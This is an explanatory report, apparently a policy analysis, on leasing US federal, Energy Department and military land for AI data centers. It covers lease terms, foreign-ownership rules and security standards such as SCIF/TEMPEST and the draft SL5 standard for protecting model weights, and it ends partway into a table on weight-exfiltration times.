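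Most of what SB Energy has gained from the government so far doesn't depend on federal land. The trade agreement provides money for the gas plants, and the Permitting Council coordinates federal permits for the private parcels. This fits Epoch AI's view that federal ownership only slightly influences where companies build.

The boundary also matters for any conditions the government might set, because terms in the department's lease with SB Energy's affiliate would apply only on the leased land unless the company agreed otherwise. OpenAI's landlord for a building on private land is SB Energy. On the federal site, OpenAI would rent from SB Energy or its affiliate, which would rent the ground from the department, so the department would normally have no direct lease with OpenAI in either case.

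### How far the Ohio project has come

Despite the March groundbreaking, SB Energy had not started building the data centers by mid-November. Four Points News' *SEC filings show that SB Energy is constructing a data center* (2026) quotes the company as saying that two of its projects were under construction, while the Ohio campus and others "remain under development". In November SB Energy told Forster that grading was beginning on a limited area that needed no further permits. It expected to start building the first 800 MW before the end of the year.

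SB Energy is also still negotiating with Pike County. Under a term sheet published by the county (Pike County, 2026), the company would pay $1.5 billion in place of property taxes, in return for a 15-year exemption on each building. The term sheet places the project "at and around" the campus and names OpenAI as the tenant. SB Energy would owe $120 million by September 2029 even if no data center was running. The county would get the rest only as buildings came into operation, so it would bear part of the risk that the campus stays smaller than planned. County commissioners approved the term sheet on November 18, but it is not binding (Salley, 2026).

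SB Energy also needs a lot of money. It had planned to go public in the fall, but The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO* reported that the offering might slip to December or 2027.

### Status of each site

| Site | Developer | Planned size | Cost and dates | Land deal | AI tenant | Is training a stated use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | SB Energy | About 10 GW, including 8 GW for computing equipment | $33.3 billion for gas plants and $4.2 billion for transmission; OpenAI gave no cost for the campus. First 800 MW in 2028, completion in 2032 | The department says it is leasing land, but SB Energy plans most buildings on private land | OpenAI, for 20 years | Yes, according to the Permitting Council |
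| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield, with NextEra for power | 1.8 GW | More than $100 billion; completion in 2031 | Developer selected in July 2026; no word on a signed lease | None named | No, only AI and high-performance computing |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum, with DC BLOX | 1 GW | None given | Phased lease under negotiation in July 2026 | None named | No |
| Idaho National Laboratory | None known | About 44,000 acres offered | Initial proposals due November 7, 2025 | Outcome unclear | None known | None known |
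| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | None known | About 245 acres offered | Proposals due December 1, 2025 | Outcome unclear | None known | None known |

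## What is the military offering on its bases?

Since October 2025 the Air Force and the Army have offered companies land for data centers at 19 bases. The Army has chosen developers for two of them, Fort Bliss in Texas and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, but apparently had not signed either lease by late November 2026. The services mostly want rent and backup power in return, and they expect most of the computing to go to commercial customers.

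### How an enhanced use lease works

An enhanced use lease lets a military service rent out land that it isn't using but wants to keep. The U.S. Army presents it as a way to turn underused parcels into money or services for soldiers, civilian staff and their families.

The U.S. Army's *Enhanced Use Lease for Commercial Data Centers*, a request for proposals from January 2026, describes the offer most clearly. A company proposes a project on all or part of the land. If the Army accepts, the company designs, finances, builds, owns and runs the data center for 50 years, possibly with a renewal. It must restore the land to its earlier condition before the lease ends. An Army appraisal sets the minimum rent. The project has to be viable without any money or commitment from the Army, so the company can't count on the military as a customer when it borrows to build.

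The Army attached a sample lease and told bidders that its substantive terms were not negotiable. But when it announced the winners two months later, it said the two sides would "finalize lease and other terms", so it's unclear how much a tenant can still change.

### The offers so far

| Offer | Bases | Land and lease | What a bidder must build | Known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force, October 2025 | Arnold (Tennessee), Davis-Monthan (Arizona), Edwards (California), McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst (New Jersey), Robins (Georgia) | 3,101 acres, up to 50 years | A data center; a power plant is optional | No bids for Arnold; no selections known elsewhere |
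| Army, January 2026 | Fort Bliss and Fort Hood (Texas), Fort Bragg (North Carolina), Dugway (Utah) | 50 years | A data center with some of its own power | Developers conditionally selected for Bliss and Dugway |
| Air Force, April 2026 | Elmendorf-Richardson, Eielson and Clear (all Alaska) | 4,700 acres in 12 parcels | A data center | Proposals were due May 29; no selections known |
| Army, June 2026 | Seven bases in Maryland, New York, Pennsylvania and New Jersey | Typically 50 years | A power plant | Developers conditionally selected for power plants at six bases in September |
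| Army, November 2026 | Blue Grass (Kentucky), Pine Bluff (Arkansas), Tooele (Utah), Sierra (California), Fort McCoy (Wisconsin), Fort Bragg, Fort Hood, Fort Rucker (Alabama), Lewis-McChord (Washington) | 25 years, with a possible extension | A power plant, preferably with a data center | Proposals due January 18, 2027 |

The U.S. Air Force started with one base, asking companies in its *Commercial Data Center RFI* whether they would want up to 620 acres at Davis-Monthan for a data center of 500 megawatts or more. By October it was inviting bids for five bases. About two-thirds of the land was at Edwards, according to Breaking Defense, and bidders needed strong finances, a record of building data centers and an estimated $250,000 to cover the government's administrative costs. The U.S. Air Force's *Request for Lease Proposal for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Data Center Development* (2025)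 required bidders to meet both numerical thresholds in Trump's order, for capital spending and for new electricity demand. Tenants would also have to arrange and pay for all their utilities, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Bases to Host AI Data Centers on Unused Land*.

At least one base attracted no bidders on those terms. Miller reported in *Notification of AI Data Center No Proposal* that the companies taking part in the selection process would not bid for the Arnold parcels. Proposals were due on May 29, 2026, although the Air Force had originally expected to select applicants in January.

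The Alaska offer is larger in total but is split into smaller parcels. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Invites AI Firms to Build up to 12 Data Centers* gives a total of 4,700 acres for the twelve parcels, an average of about 390 acres each, which is less than half the area of OpenAI's Abilene campus.

The Army has got further and has picked companies for two bases. According to the consultancy Strategic Partnerships, bidders in its January round had to plan at least 100 megawatts of on-site generation and show how they would power the finished data center within five years of signing. In March the Army picked the investment firm Carlyle for about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss. It picked CyrusOne, a data center company owned by funds run by KKR and BlackRock, for about 1,201 acres at Dugway. Bloomberg Law's *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026) reported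 that the companies were expected to invest billions of dollars in each project. Both parcels are bigger than the Abilene campus, so they have room for frontier training. In its announcement, the Army didn't say how much power either would have or name an AI company as a user.

The U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026) projected that the first usable part of the Fort Bliss data center would open in fiscal year 2027, and the first part of the one at Dugway in fiscal year 2029. The Fort Bliss date now looks too early for anything large. When J News Network's *Army offers land at nine bases for power plants and data centers* (2026) described Carlyle's selection as still conditional, the company had about ten months until the fiscal year's end on September 30, 2027, less than half the estimated building time of the Abilene campus.

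In March, the Army did not announce a developer for Fort Hood or Fort Bragg. It offered land at both bases again in November, and this time it would not consider a data center without a power plant.

### From rent to backup power

The Army's priorities shifted during 2026. In January its stated objective was "to maximize the financial return" from the land. By June it was asking for power plants at seven bases, and the U.S. Army's *Army launches tranche II of Strategic Capital Initiatives focused on energy resilience* (2026) made backup power a mandatory condition of the lease. The tenant would normally sell its electricity to outside customers. If the grid failed for more than four hours, the plant would have to disconnect from it and supply the base, for at least 14 days if necessary. This duty did not count as the main rent, which the tenant would owe separately, preferably as improvements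 to the base. Patel (2026) reports in *Army Selects Three Developers for Commercial Power Projects at Six Installations* that in September the Army conditionally selected three developers to negotiate leases for power plants at six bases, and that their plans include nuclear power.

The November 19 request combines power plants and data centers. Wilkins (2026) explained in *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers* that it is part of the Strategic Capital Initiative, a program that began in February to bring private equity and investment bank money into military infrastructure. Interest in doing business with the Army seems high. In June, Myers (2026) reported in *The Army wants to build a better data center* that a call for industry ideas had drawn 200 proposals, though not all were necessarily for data centers.

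A bidder in the November round can propose a power plant alone or one with a data center next to it. The plant could use gas turbines, fuel cells, hydrogen, advanced nuclear reactors, or solar panels paired with a source that can run on demand. It must restore power to the base within one hour of a grid outage, down from four hours in the June round, and keep it going for at least 14 days. Most bases will need much longer than 14 days, because new Pentagon rules require them to be able to run for at least three months without outside supplies, according to Cook (2026), in *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*.

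This arrangement makes sense for the Army because a data center gives the power plant a large customer next door and helps pay for backup power that the base could not justify alone. The appeal to a data center company is less obvious, because the developer must also finance a power plant and serve the base first in an outage. However, many developers are already planning their own gas plants.

The U.S. Air Force (2025) asked for less in its September 2025 notice, saying it was mainly seeking ground rent and did not require backup power. If a tenant builds a power plant, the Air Force wants the first right to the plant's electricity during an outage, under a separate agreement.

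### Who would use the computing?

Data centers on Air Force land would mainly serve commercial users. The U.S. Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions* states that the data centers are not primarily for military data and that the Air Force neither requires nor guarantees its own use of them. An Air Force unit could still become a customer, but it would need to negotiate a contract separate from the lease.

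Army officials have described their projects in more military terms. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll called the Fort Bliss and Dugway data centers "a critical resource", and the Army said they would increase computing power for its forces. But the Army had asked for commercial data centers that would be viable without its business, and its announcement mentioned no contract to buy computing time. The Army may well become a customer later, but nothing it has published so far reserves any of the chips for military use.

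In the November request, by contrast, the Army's first preference for the data center part is a hardened, physically isolated campus for Top Secret work, according to J News Network. The campus would be built to ICD 705, the intelligence agencies' standard for rooms and buildings that hold their most closely guarded information. Only agencies and their contractors do Top Secret work, so a private owner would be building mainly for the government. That seems like a risky investment unless the Army or another agency commits to buying the computing.

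The Army's second preference is a hyperscale facility for AI and high-performance computing, which is a very large data center like those that big cloud companies run. The Army wants its power usage effectiveness to be 1.15 or less. This is the ratio of all the electricity a data center uses to the electricity that reaches the computing equipment, so cooling and other overhead could add at most 15%. The Army could accept this kind of facility, and it would suit a frontier developer better than the Army's first choice.

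### Is any of this meant to protect AI developers?

The Air Force and the Army are offering to lease land on their bases for data centers, but probably not as a way to secure frontier models. The published texts of the Air Force's October request and the Army's January request don't mention frontier training or the protection of model weights. Biden's order, which covered both, was no longer in force when the services invited bids. The services now justify the leases by the value of the land, the need for reliable power and the importance of AI to the country. Robert Moriarty, the Air Force official in charge of bases, said in April that the Alaska leases would support the AI industry while "generating value" for the service's own missions. He did not suggest that a company's models would be safer there.

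The Army asked bidders in January to submit a plan for dealing with cyber, physical and supply-chain risks, according to DefenseScoop's *Army looks to lease out land on 4 military installations*. This makes bidders consider the risks but leaves them to propose the protections. The preference for Top Secret campuses would lead to much stronger security. That security is meant to guard government secrets, but it would also protect the weights of a developer that kept them in such a building.

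The Air Force prefers to keep its tenants outside the guarded area. It plans to "move the fence" where feasible, so that construction workers and data center staff can reach the site without passing through base security. Where it can't, those workers and staff will have to meet the base's entry requirements. Moving the fence is convenient for a commercial tenant, but a data center on Air Force land could then have only the guards that the company hires.

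Trump's order also told the Interior Department to offer suitable sites for data centers. Its Bureau of Land Management oversees about a tenth of US land, much of it open desert and rangeland used for grazing, mining, energy and recreation. Interior land is usually unfenced. A company that builds there might get plenty of space and a remote location, but it would have to provide all of its own security, whereas a military base has armed guards nearby who could be part of an agreement.

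### Objections from veterans and neighbors

Shortly before the Army published its November request, Veterans for Public Lands called for a pause on building data centers on public land. Former service members founded the nonpartisan group to protect federal land such as national parks, according to Kime (2026), in *Veterans call for protecting public lands amid data center push*. Cook places the call amid wider worries about local communities, water and energy. The pause would cover much more than military bases, and the Army went ahead with its offer.

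Local objections are more specific. WHRO's *Military data centers are sparking opposition* (2026) describes an Alaska family whose favorite spot, in a military recreation area, is on a possible data center site near Eielson. Local leaders there and near other bases may have no power to stop such projects, and some are reluctant to oppose the military, which their communities have traditionally supported.

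Jason Walter, an economist at the University of Tulsa, told DefenseScoop that a data center at Fort Hood would probably affect the nearby city of Copperas Cove and some of its water. He was also concerned that a site on federal land may be exempt from local taxes while still requiring new infrastructure, and that rent paid in kind could make this worse. This seems to be the strongest of the objections, because the lease is designed to benefit the base, and a new building or backup power supply for the Army does not pay for a town's roads or water pipes.

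The Army has responded mostly by describing its procedures. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that it follows all applicable environmental laws and considers community effects when it chooses parcels. There is some evidence for this at Fort Bliss, where the Army cut the land on offer to 1,384 acres for cultural and environmental reasons. It also required bidders to describe how they would consult local people, partly to judge the risk of opposition to the project.

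The November request goes further on water, requiring projects to be at least neutral in their net water use. The Army also wants them to avoid aquifers and use sources such as reused industrial water. If the Army enforces these terms, they would address one of the most common complaints about data centers. The Air Force has promised to complete the required environmental reviews before it signs any lease, and it asks bidders to show how they would keep energy and water affordable for their neighbors.

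## What security and access terms come with a lease on federal land?

The Energy Department's published lease terms deal mostly with who owns the tenant and what the tenant does to the land. The most detailed terms are in its request for proposals for Oak Ridge, which strictly limits foreign ownership and requires each bidder to submit a security plan that covers cyber risks. The request does not mention model weights, and it requires no background checks or clearances for the people who would run the data center.

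The eventual leases may differ from these terms. The department temporarily paused all its requests for AI and energy projects on its land pending a review, according to a January 2026 notice reproduced in BidPulsar's *Request for Proposals* (2026). It must have resumed some of them, since it picked companies for Savannah River and Paducah that July.

### Fences, guards and the right to enter

Neither of the two areas on offer at Oak Ridge comes with a guarded perimeter. The parcel beside the laboratory is outside the laboratory's fence. The other area is in an industrial park on the site of K-25, a demolished uranium enrichment plant, next to a museum and a viewing center that receive visitors every day. The Department of Energy listed no site-specific security protocols for the industrial park. If the government decides a fence is necessary, the tenant must pay for it and build it to a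 government-approved design. The department's request doesn't mention guards, but the tenant would presumably have to pay for them too, since it pays for everything else.

The department's staff and agents could enter the property at reasonable times, and at any time in an emergency. They could enter for any purpose "not inconsistent with" the tenant's permitted use, which is broad enough to cover an ordinary inspection. This right of entry does not let them examine the computers, and the request gives officials no access to model weights, training records or logs. A developer would probably want the lease to specify which rooms officials may enter and who must accompany them, because every extra person near the machines is a security risk.

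Savannah River is a working nuclear site that controls who enters. According to Sweetspot's *Request for Proposals*, a summary of the solicitation on a website that tracks government contracts, people working in a tenant's facility would not need security clearances but would have to follow badging and access rules to enter the site. These rules give a data center an outer layer of protection that the Oak Ridge parcels lack, though a badge may not require a background check.

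The National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025) makes the private partner responsible for building, operating and decommissioning the project at Savannah River. The tenant would therefore probably pay for guards at its own building, while the government kept paying for the guards who protect the wider site. Neither the announcement nor Sweetspot's summary mentions charging the tenant for the site's guards.

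### Who may own the tenant

At Oak Ridge, a bidder must be organized under US law, have a physical place of business in the United States, and be majority owned and controlled domestically. The department will not consider offers from foreign persons or organizations.

It also bans "entities of concern", which Congress defined in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. The term covers any entity on one of four government lists, including the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies and the Commerce Department's Entity List of foreign parties subject to export restrictions. The Energy Secretary can also add anyone judged to pose an unmanageable threat to national security or an unmanageable risk of stealing American intellectual property. Congress wrote the ban mainly for recipients of the Energy Department's money. The department extended it at Oak Ridge to everyone taking part in the project,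 even though the tenant would be paying the government.

Bidders must disclose their foreign connections and those of each participant, and update the disclosures within 15 business days of learning of a change. The department may also add the clauses in Appendix C to a lease. These would require the tenant to give advance notice of new investments, loans, joint ventures and technology licenses involving a "foreign country of concern", a term that in federal research law covers China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The tenant would also have to report every change to its board, including each director's citizenship and voting rights.

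The department then reviews the bidder and its partners for undue foreign influence, and it continues to do so throughout the lease. It can demand that a person or company leave the project. If it finds a significant risk that nobody can sufficiently reduce, it can reject the bidder or end the lease. The tenant cannot appeal the department's decision.

These rules are much stricter than the terms the department accepted at its Portsmouth site in Ohio, where it never issued a request like this one. The developer there, SB Energy, is Japanese-owned and would probably have failed Oak Ridge's ownership test. The department seems willing to accept an owner from an allied country when the deal is attractive enough.

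Ownership rules offer some protection for AI models, because an investor or supplier might use its position to get inside a data center. They don't help against hackers or an American employee bribed by a foreign government.

### What the security plan covers

The security plan is the only term at Oak Ridge that clearly covers cybersecurity. Each bidder had to propose a plan to reduce "cyber, physical, supply chain, and other security risks". The department expected to refine the plan with the winning bidder, using existing standards, and to review and monitor security throughout the lease. It could demand further protections, and could terminate the lease if a serious risk remained.

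This is the nearest equivalent to the security duties in Biden's revoked order. The department could still require the tenant to protect model weights when it negotiates the final plan. But it did not name a standard or say what kind of attacker the tenant must be able to stop, so the plan's security could fall anywhere on RAND's scale.

The department also seems at least as concerned about the risks a tenant poses to the laboratory as about spies targeting the tenant. The final plan must fit "the security needs of the site", and the tenant may not build or do anything that harms the site's security. These demands are reasonable for a landlord that runs a national laboratory, but a tenant could meet them and still have poor protection for its own models.

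A strong security plan would not have helped a bidder much. The department ranked five factors for choosing among proposals, and the most important were the return to the government and the bidder's finances. The security plan was one of 17 elements of the project plan, which was in the least important group. A separate factor, with somewhat more weight, covered whether bidders were willing to comply with the site's security requirements.

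Staff vetting is even more limited. The department could exclude an individual because of foreign influence, but that power does not amount to vetting every technician with physical access to a server.

Appendix C would also require the tenant to tell the department in advance about certain changes to the project's equipment, such as adding internet-connected devices from a country of concern or equipment whose source code was written there. The tenant would have to report any entity from such a country that would get physical or remote access to the equipment. These terms could help protect model weights, because a compromised component could give an attacker a way to copy them. But the tenant would only have to give notice, and the department would then decide whether to demand changes.

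### What the laboratory would get

In its announcement, the Department of Energy described the Oak Ridge offer as "more than a ground lease" because it could lead to a partnership with the laboratory. In its request, the department asks bidders for the parcel beside the laboratory to explain how being close to it would help them innovate. One stated aim is to "prioritize" the laboratory's "sovereign AI capabilities". The department does not define this phrase, which could mean computing or models that the laboratory controls itself.

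Bidders could offer computing time to the department or its researchers, possibly as part of the rent. The department could favor projects that gave the site access to computing and power, but it made no commitment to buy anything, and each project had to be viable without its business. The laboratory's benefits therefore depend almost entirely on what a bidder offers and what the two sides agree to.

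Paying rent in computing time could also make a tenant ineligible for a federal loan guarantee. The department encouraged bidders to consider its loan program, but the law generally bars it from guaranteeing loans to projects that receive other federal support. The law makes an exception for projects on leased federal land if the tenant pays full market rent entirely in cash. A large, dedicated purchase of computing by the laboratory might also make a project ineligible, although ordinary commercial purchases may not.

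### Restrictions on the land

The tenant takes the land as it is. It may not use the groundwater at either Oak Ridge area, and it needs the department's approval to dig at K-25, where contamination remains. It also needs permission to connect to the department's power lines or other utilities.

Another possible clause in Appendix C would bar the tenant from materially interfering with the department's work. If the department built something new or changed a program, the tenant would have to make "reasonable modifications" to its own activities. These might be as minor as rerouting trucks, but a company running a frontier training cluster around the clock would want to know exactly what counts as reasonable.

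### Default, termination and removal

The department issued a draft ground lease for the parcel beside the laboratory. Sweetspot's *Request for Proposals* for Oak Ridge summarizes what the draft covers but doesn't quote its clauses. The department would keep rights of entry and security, and the tenant would accept liability for injuries and property damage related to its use of the land. The draft left the rent open. In answers to bidders, the department proposed a term of 20 to 30 years with options to renew.

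According to the summary, the department could terminate the lease because of a national emergency or a change in the laboratory's mission. Perkins Coie's *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power* lists the national energy emergency that Trump declared in January 2025 among the policies behind the land offers. If any declared emergency were enough, the department could have terminated the lease on the day it signed it, so the emergency clause is presumably narrower. The mission clause may worry a tenant more, because the department has a large say in the laboratory's mission. Either clause could give the government bargaining power over the tenant, even if the government never invoked the clause.

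The request leaves most of the rules on default to the lease, but it restricts "cross-default" terms, under which failing to meet one obligation automatically counts as a default on another. The tenant needs the department's approval to tie the lease, or the project's assets and revenues, to its other debts through such terms. This reduces the chance that trouble elsewhere in the tenant's business will cause the data center to fail.

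The government may also try to buy a tenant out. Latitude Media reported that the Interior Department has paid offshore wind developers billions of dollars since March 2026 to give up their federal leases. State attorneys general and members of Congress dispute its authority to do so. If the courts allow these buyouts, the government could try the same with a data center, though the tenant would at least be compensated.

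When the lease ends, the tenant must restore the land and remove any structures and improvements the government specifies. The government can instead keep some or all of them without paying. That right would probably cover the building and its cooling and power systems, but it is less clear whether it would cover the chips. The chips are worth far more than most of what a landlord normally takes over, so a tenant should get its ownership of them in writing. The request also has no rule on wiping or destroying the drives that hold model weights.

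The tenant of the parcel beside the laboratory must finish clearing and restoring the site at least 24 months before the lease ends. It would lose at least two years of a 20-year lease, plus the time needed for demolition. At K-25, the tenant can do this work in the 24 months after the lease ends. Tenants at both sites must post a bond to cover the cost.

### An example: a foreign investor and an AI subtenant

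Suppose an American data center company has leased the parcel beside the laboratory on these terms. It now wants to sell 40% of the project to a fund from an allied country and sublet the building to a frontier AI developer.

The company may not transfer ownership of the project "in whole or in part" without the department's written approval, so it needs that approval for the sale. That restriction would be harder to apply if the fund instead bought shares in the tenant's parent company. But the department told bidders that mergers and acquisitions would need its consent, so it probably expects to have to approve those deals too.

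If the fund bought a 40% stake, Americans would still own most of the company, but the fund might gain some control through board seats or a veto over major decisions. The company would have to update its disclosures, and the department would review the fund for undue foreign influence. The department could refuse the sale, or approve it only if the fund gave up some of its rights.

The deal might also need review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that examines foreign investments for national security risks. The department asked bidders to explain how they would handle any CFIUS filing. CFIUS has its own legal powers, so the landlord's approval would not replace a CFIUS review.

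If the fund wanted 60%, the tenant would no longer meet the ownership test it had to pass as a bidder. The department would have strong grounds to refuse, although the request does not explicitly extend the test past signing. If the fund were an entity of concern, the ban would exclude it whatever the size of its stake.

The sublease needs separate written approval, which the department may withhold "for any justifiable reason". It could object to the developer's foreign investors, or perhaps to weak security if that endangered the site. It could also use its approval to ask for protections that the original lease lacked, such as a standard for guarding model weights, but the request does not require it to do so.

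The tenant might avoid the sublease clause by keeping control of the building and selling the developer computing time over the internet, because a cloud customer doesn't normally rent any part of the property. Bidders had to describe who would use the data center, so the department could write limits on customers into the lease, but the published clauses do not clearly require it to approve each customer. The equipment clause in Appendix C might apply to a customer from a country of concern because it covers remote access, though it is probably meant mainly for suppliers who maintain machines from abroad.

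The department therefore has considerable power over who owns the project and who occupies the building, but much less over who uses the chips.

### How the other offers compare

| Offer | Lease length | Known limits on foreign ownership | Known security and access terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | 20 to 30 years, renewable | Majority domestic ownership and control; no entities of concern | Security plan; no guarded perimeter |
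| Savannah River | Up to 50 years | Majority domestic ownership; review for foreign influence | Badges to enter the site; no clearances for data center staff |
| Idaho | At least 10 years of operation, renewable | None known | None known |
| Paducah | Up to 10 years at first under the law the department plans to use, with longer renewals possible | None known | None known |
| Army, January 2026 | 50 years | None known | Bidder's plan for cyber, physical and supply-chain risks |

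Savannah River's ownership rules are much like Oak Ridge's, and its security terms could still become stricter. Any agreement is subject to safety and security evaluations, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center and Energy Project* (2026).

At the Idaho site, the Department of Energy provides tenants with little beyond the land. Hogan Lovells' *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects* reports that the department will not share its internal power network or water rights, or provide a fiber connection. It has historically encouraged tenants to sign separate service contracts with the company that runs the laboratory, so a data center might be able to buy some site services that way. Holland & Knight (2025) notes that applicants could propose to supply computing to the department, as at Oak Ridge, but that projects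 had to be viable without direct government funding. According to Mondaq, the initial lease would cover at least ten years of operation, and the department would consider renewing it after a formal review.

Paducah's short first term could matter more. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CX-270971* (2026) records a plan to lease about 785 acres there under the Hall Amendment, the part of section 7256 that sets the ten-year limit. If Brookfield signed a ten-year lease in 2026 and finished building in 2031 as planned, it would have only about five years of full operation before needing a renewal. It would probably want a firm renewal option before borrowing tens of billions of dollars.

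The Army's January request, like Oak Ridge's, leaves the bidder to propose the security protections. But the Army presented its main lease terms as fixed, while the Energy Department planned to negotiate its leases after choosing a company. A developer therefore has more room to ask for strong security at an Energy Department site, but the two sides could also more easily agree to very little security.

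## What would a data center built to government high-security standards require?

The most secure design yet described in detail for frontier training would put the chips in windowless, shielded buildings with no internet connection, where vetted staff never work alone. This design comes from a private group's draft, because the government's own standard for AI data centers was still at an early stage in mid-2026. The draft borrows heavily from older rules for classified rooms and secure clouds, which were not written for gigawatt campuses.

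### Rules for rooms that hold secrets

The Army wants its Top Secret campuses to meet Intelligence Community Directive 705, which dates from 2010 and covers rooms and buildings called sensitive compartmented information facilities, or SCIFs. Many SCIFs are offices, meeting rooms or modest server rooms. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which summarizes the directive and its technical rules, describes a continuous shell of walls, floor and ceiling that must muffle conversations. The pipes, ducts and cables that pass through the shell must not weaken it.

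Sensors cover the entrances and the space inside. Guards must respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if the secret material is locked in approved containers, or within five if it is kept outside them (open storage). A hall of running servers would probably count as open storage, so a remote desert campus would need its own guards close by.

A second set of rules deals with electronic leaks. Computers give off faint radio waves and disturb the power lines that feed them, and a spy nearby can sometimes recover data from these signals. The government calls both the problem and the defenses against it TEMPEST. The defenses include metal shielding, equipment that smooths the power supply, and a ban on wireless devices. A National Security Agency specification for shielded enclosures calls for 100 decibels of attenuation, which lets through one ten-billionth of a signal's power. Commercial data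 centers seldom have comparable protection. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) found that current data center standards rarely recommend sufficient controls on such leaks outside classified settings.

### Rules for secure clouds

FedRAMP High, FedRAMP's strictest tier, is for unclassified data whose loss could do severe harm. On the Pentagon's own scale of impact levels, level 5 covers its more sensitive unclassified data and level 6 covers classified information up to Secret.

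These rules draw on NIST's catalog of security controls, SP 800-53, which covers areas including logins, activity records, encryption, staff screening and breach response. According to the *SL5 Control Catalog*, a website that builds on the Pentagon's rules, level 6 starts from FedRAMP High and adds controls for national security systems and classified information. All of these rules are written for cloud data centers where agencies store data and run software.

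RAND used some of the same rules as benchmarks for its own security levels. A company at SL4 would comply with FedRAMP High, while one at SL5 would need protection equivalent to that for Top Secret compartmented intelligence. Impact level 6 covers information only up to Secret, so a cloud accredited at that level could still fall well short of SL5.

Conventional cloud security concentrates on traffic entering and leaving the data center, but in a training cluster most traffic runs between chips inside it, and the Foundation for American Innovation found that this traffic may move too fast to inspect. Developers also save checkpoints regularly during training so that they can restart after a failure. Each checkpoint is a portable copy of the model, and existing standards don't adequately cover the systems that store checkpoints.

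### What followed the AI Action Plan

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended "new technical standards for high-security AI data centers". According to the American National Standards Institute's *White House Releases New AI Action Plan* (2025), the plan put the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST in charge of the standards, working with industry.

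A year later, NIST published a first piece, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft that was open for public comment until September 25. It analyzed threats to the computing environment and made basic recommendations, but left the site perimeter, the buildings, the controls for power and cooling, the suppliers and the staff to later work. A host government would be best placed to help with most of these. Guo and Tomlinson also wrote that AI data center security still lacked established standards.

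Tomlinson works at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the AI Safety Institute. The center is now doing work similar to what Biden's order assigned to the institute, but no known lease requires anyone to follow the results.

More standards may be coming. NIST (2026) put the center's framework for a fuller standard on a workshop agenda, along with a RAND standard for SL3 and the private SL5 draft. The European standards body ETSI has published security requirements for the computing platforms that host AI, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*. For now, a developer can treat its campus as an ordinary data center or improvise its own security rules.

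### What SL5 would add

RAND based its 2024 benchmarks largely on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It called for eight independent security layers at SL5, each meant to hold even if all the others fail, compared with two at SL3. The experts disagreed most about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. SL5 therefore began as a summary of divided expert opinion, and nobody had tested it as a design.

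The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, has tried to turn the idea into something a company could build. In her talk *Security* that May, co-lead Lisa Thiergart described it as a group of around 40 people. By the time it published version 0.1 of its standard in March 2026, it had about 100 people on the technical side alone, including security engineers from frontier developers. The task force is planning for an attack by about 1,000 people with several years and up to $1 billion. It wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. The first version of the standard is far from complete because it covers only measures that take years to prepare.

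**Network isolation.** The draft's main use case is a company that uses its best models internally to do AI research. All the work takes place on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to outside networks. The weights stay in "weight enclaves" that run only tested and cryptographically signed code, and researchers cannot write and run code interactively there. A model in the enclave can design experiments, but they run elsewhere on the isolated network. New data from outside waits in a separate area while software and people screen it for hidden attacks. The task force admits that nobody can yet screen data reliably against a sophisticated attacker.

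**Hardware.** The AI chips would have to protect the model's weights even if an attacker controlled the server. Nvidia's Blackwell chips fall short because some of their protection depends on the server's main processor. Buyers would need to ask for better protection while a chip is still being designed, years before delivery. They would then test a sample of the finished chips and use X-rays and electrical tests to check critical parts for tampering.

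**Staff.** The draft sorts employees into five tiers. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modeled on the one for government clearances, and investigators interview candidates for the top two tiers, along with the candidates' references. The company rescreens people in the top tier every 13 months. Only they may enter the secure area without an escort, and two authorized people must be present at all times.

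**Buildings.** The secure area follows applicable SCIF rules, including the TEMPEST protections. People enter through a small chamber with interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind them. Racks that process the protected models have their own shielded enclosures inside the shielded building.

The task force acknowledges limits on what a company can do alone. Private investigators can use only records legally open to them, and the task force suggests in its draft that adequate vetting may need government help. The company's own security chief would certify the building, and the task force asks whether this gives as much assurance as government accreditation. The National Security Agency certifies stronger encryption devices than the draft requires, but only the government and its contractors can get them.

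These gaps seem to be the best argument for state involvement, and the government could fill most of them without owning the land. Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024 study, goes further in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* and proposes a national effort to reach SL5.

### How long would it take to copy a model?

Weights are easier to defend than most secrets because they are so large. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out that nobody can memorize terabytes or pass them on in conversation. RAND and the SL5 Task Force both take advantage of the weights' size by using hardware to limit how much data can leave. RAND suggested capping the total data that leaves an SL4 system in a year at about 5% of the size of the weights.

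Suppose a model has one trillion weights, each stored in 16 bits (two bytes). The weights take up 2 terabytes (2,000 gigabytes), which a thief could copy in 160 seconds over a link that carries 100 gigabits per second. Under the 5% limit, only 100 gigabytes could leave each year, so copying the model would take 20 years. That limit averages about 25 kilobits per second, less than half the speed of a late-1990s dial-up modem.

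A thief could take less data and still have a useful model. Models still work fairly well with only 4 bits per weight, which cuts the file to a quarter of its size. Many models also consist of separate "experts", and RAND warned that stealing perhaps a quarter of the weights might be enough to gain dangerous capabilities. It advised setting limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are.

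| What the thief copies | Size | Time at 100 GB a year |
|---|---|---|
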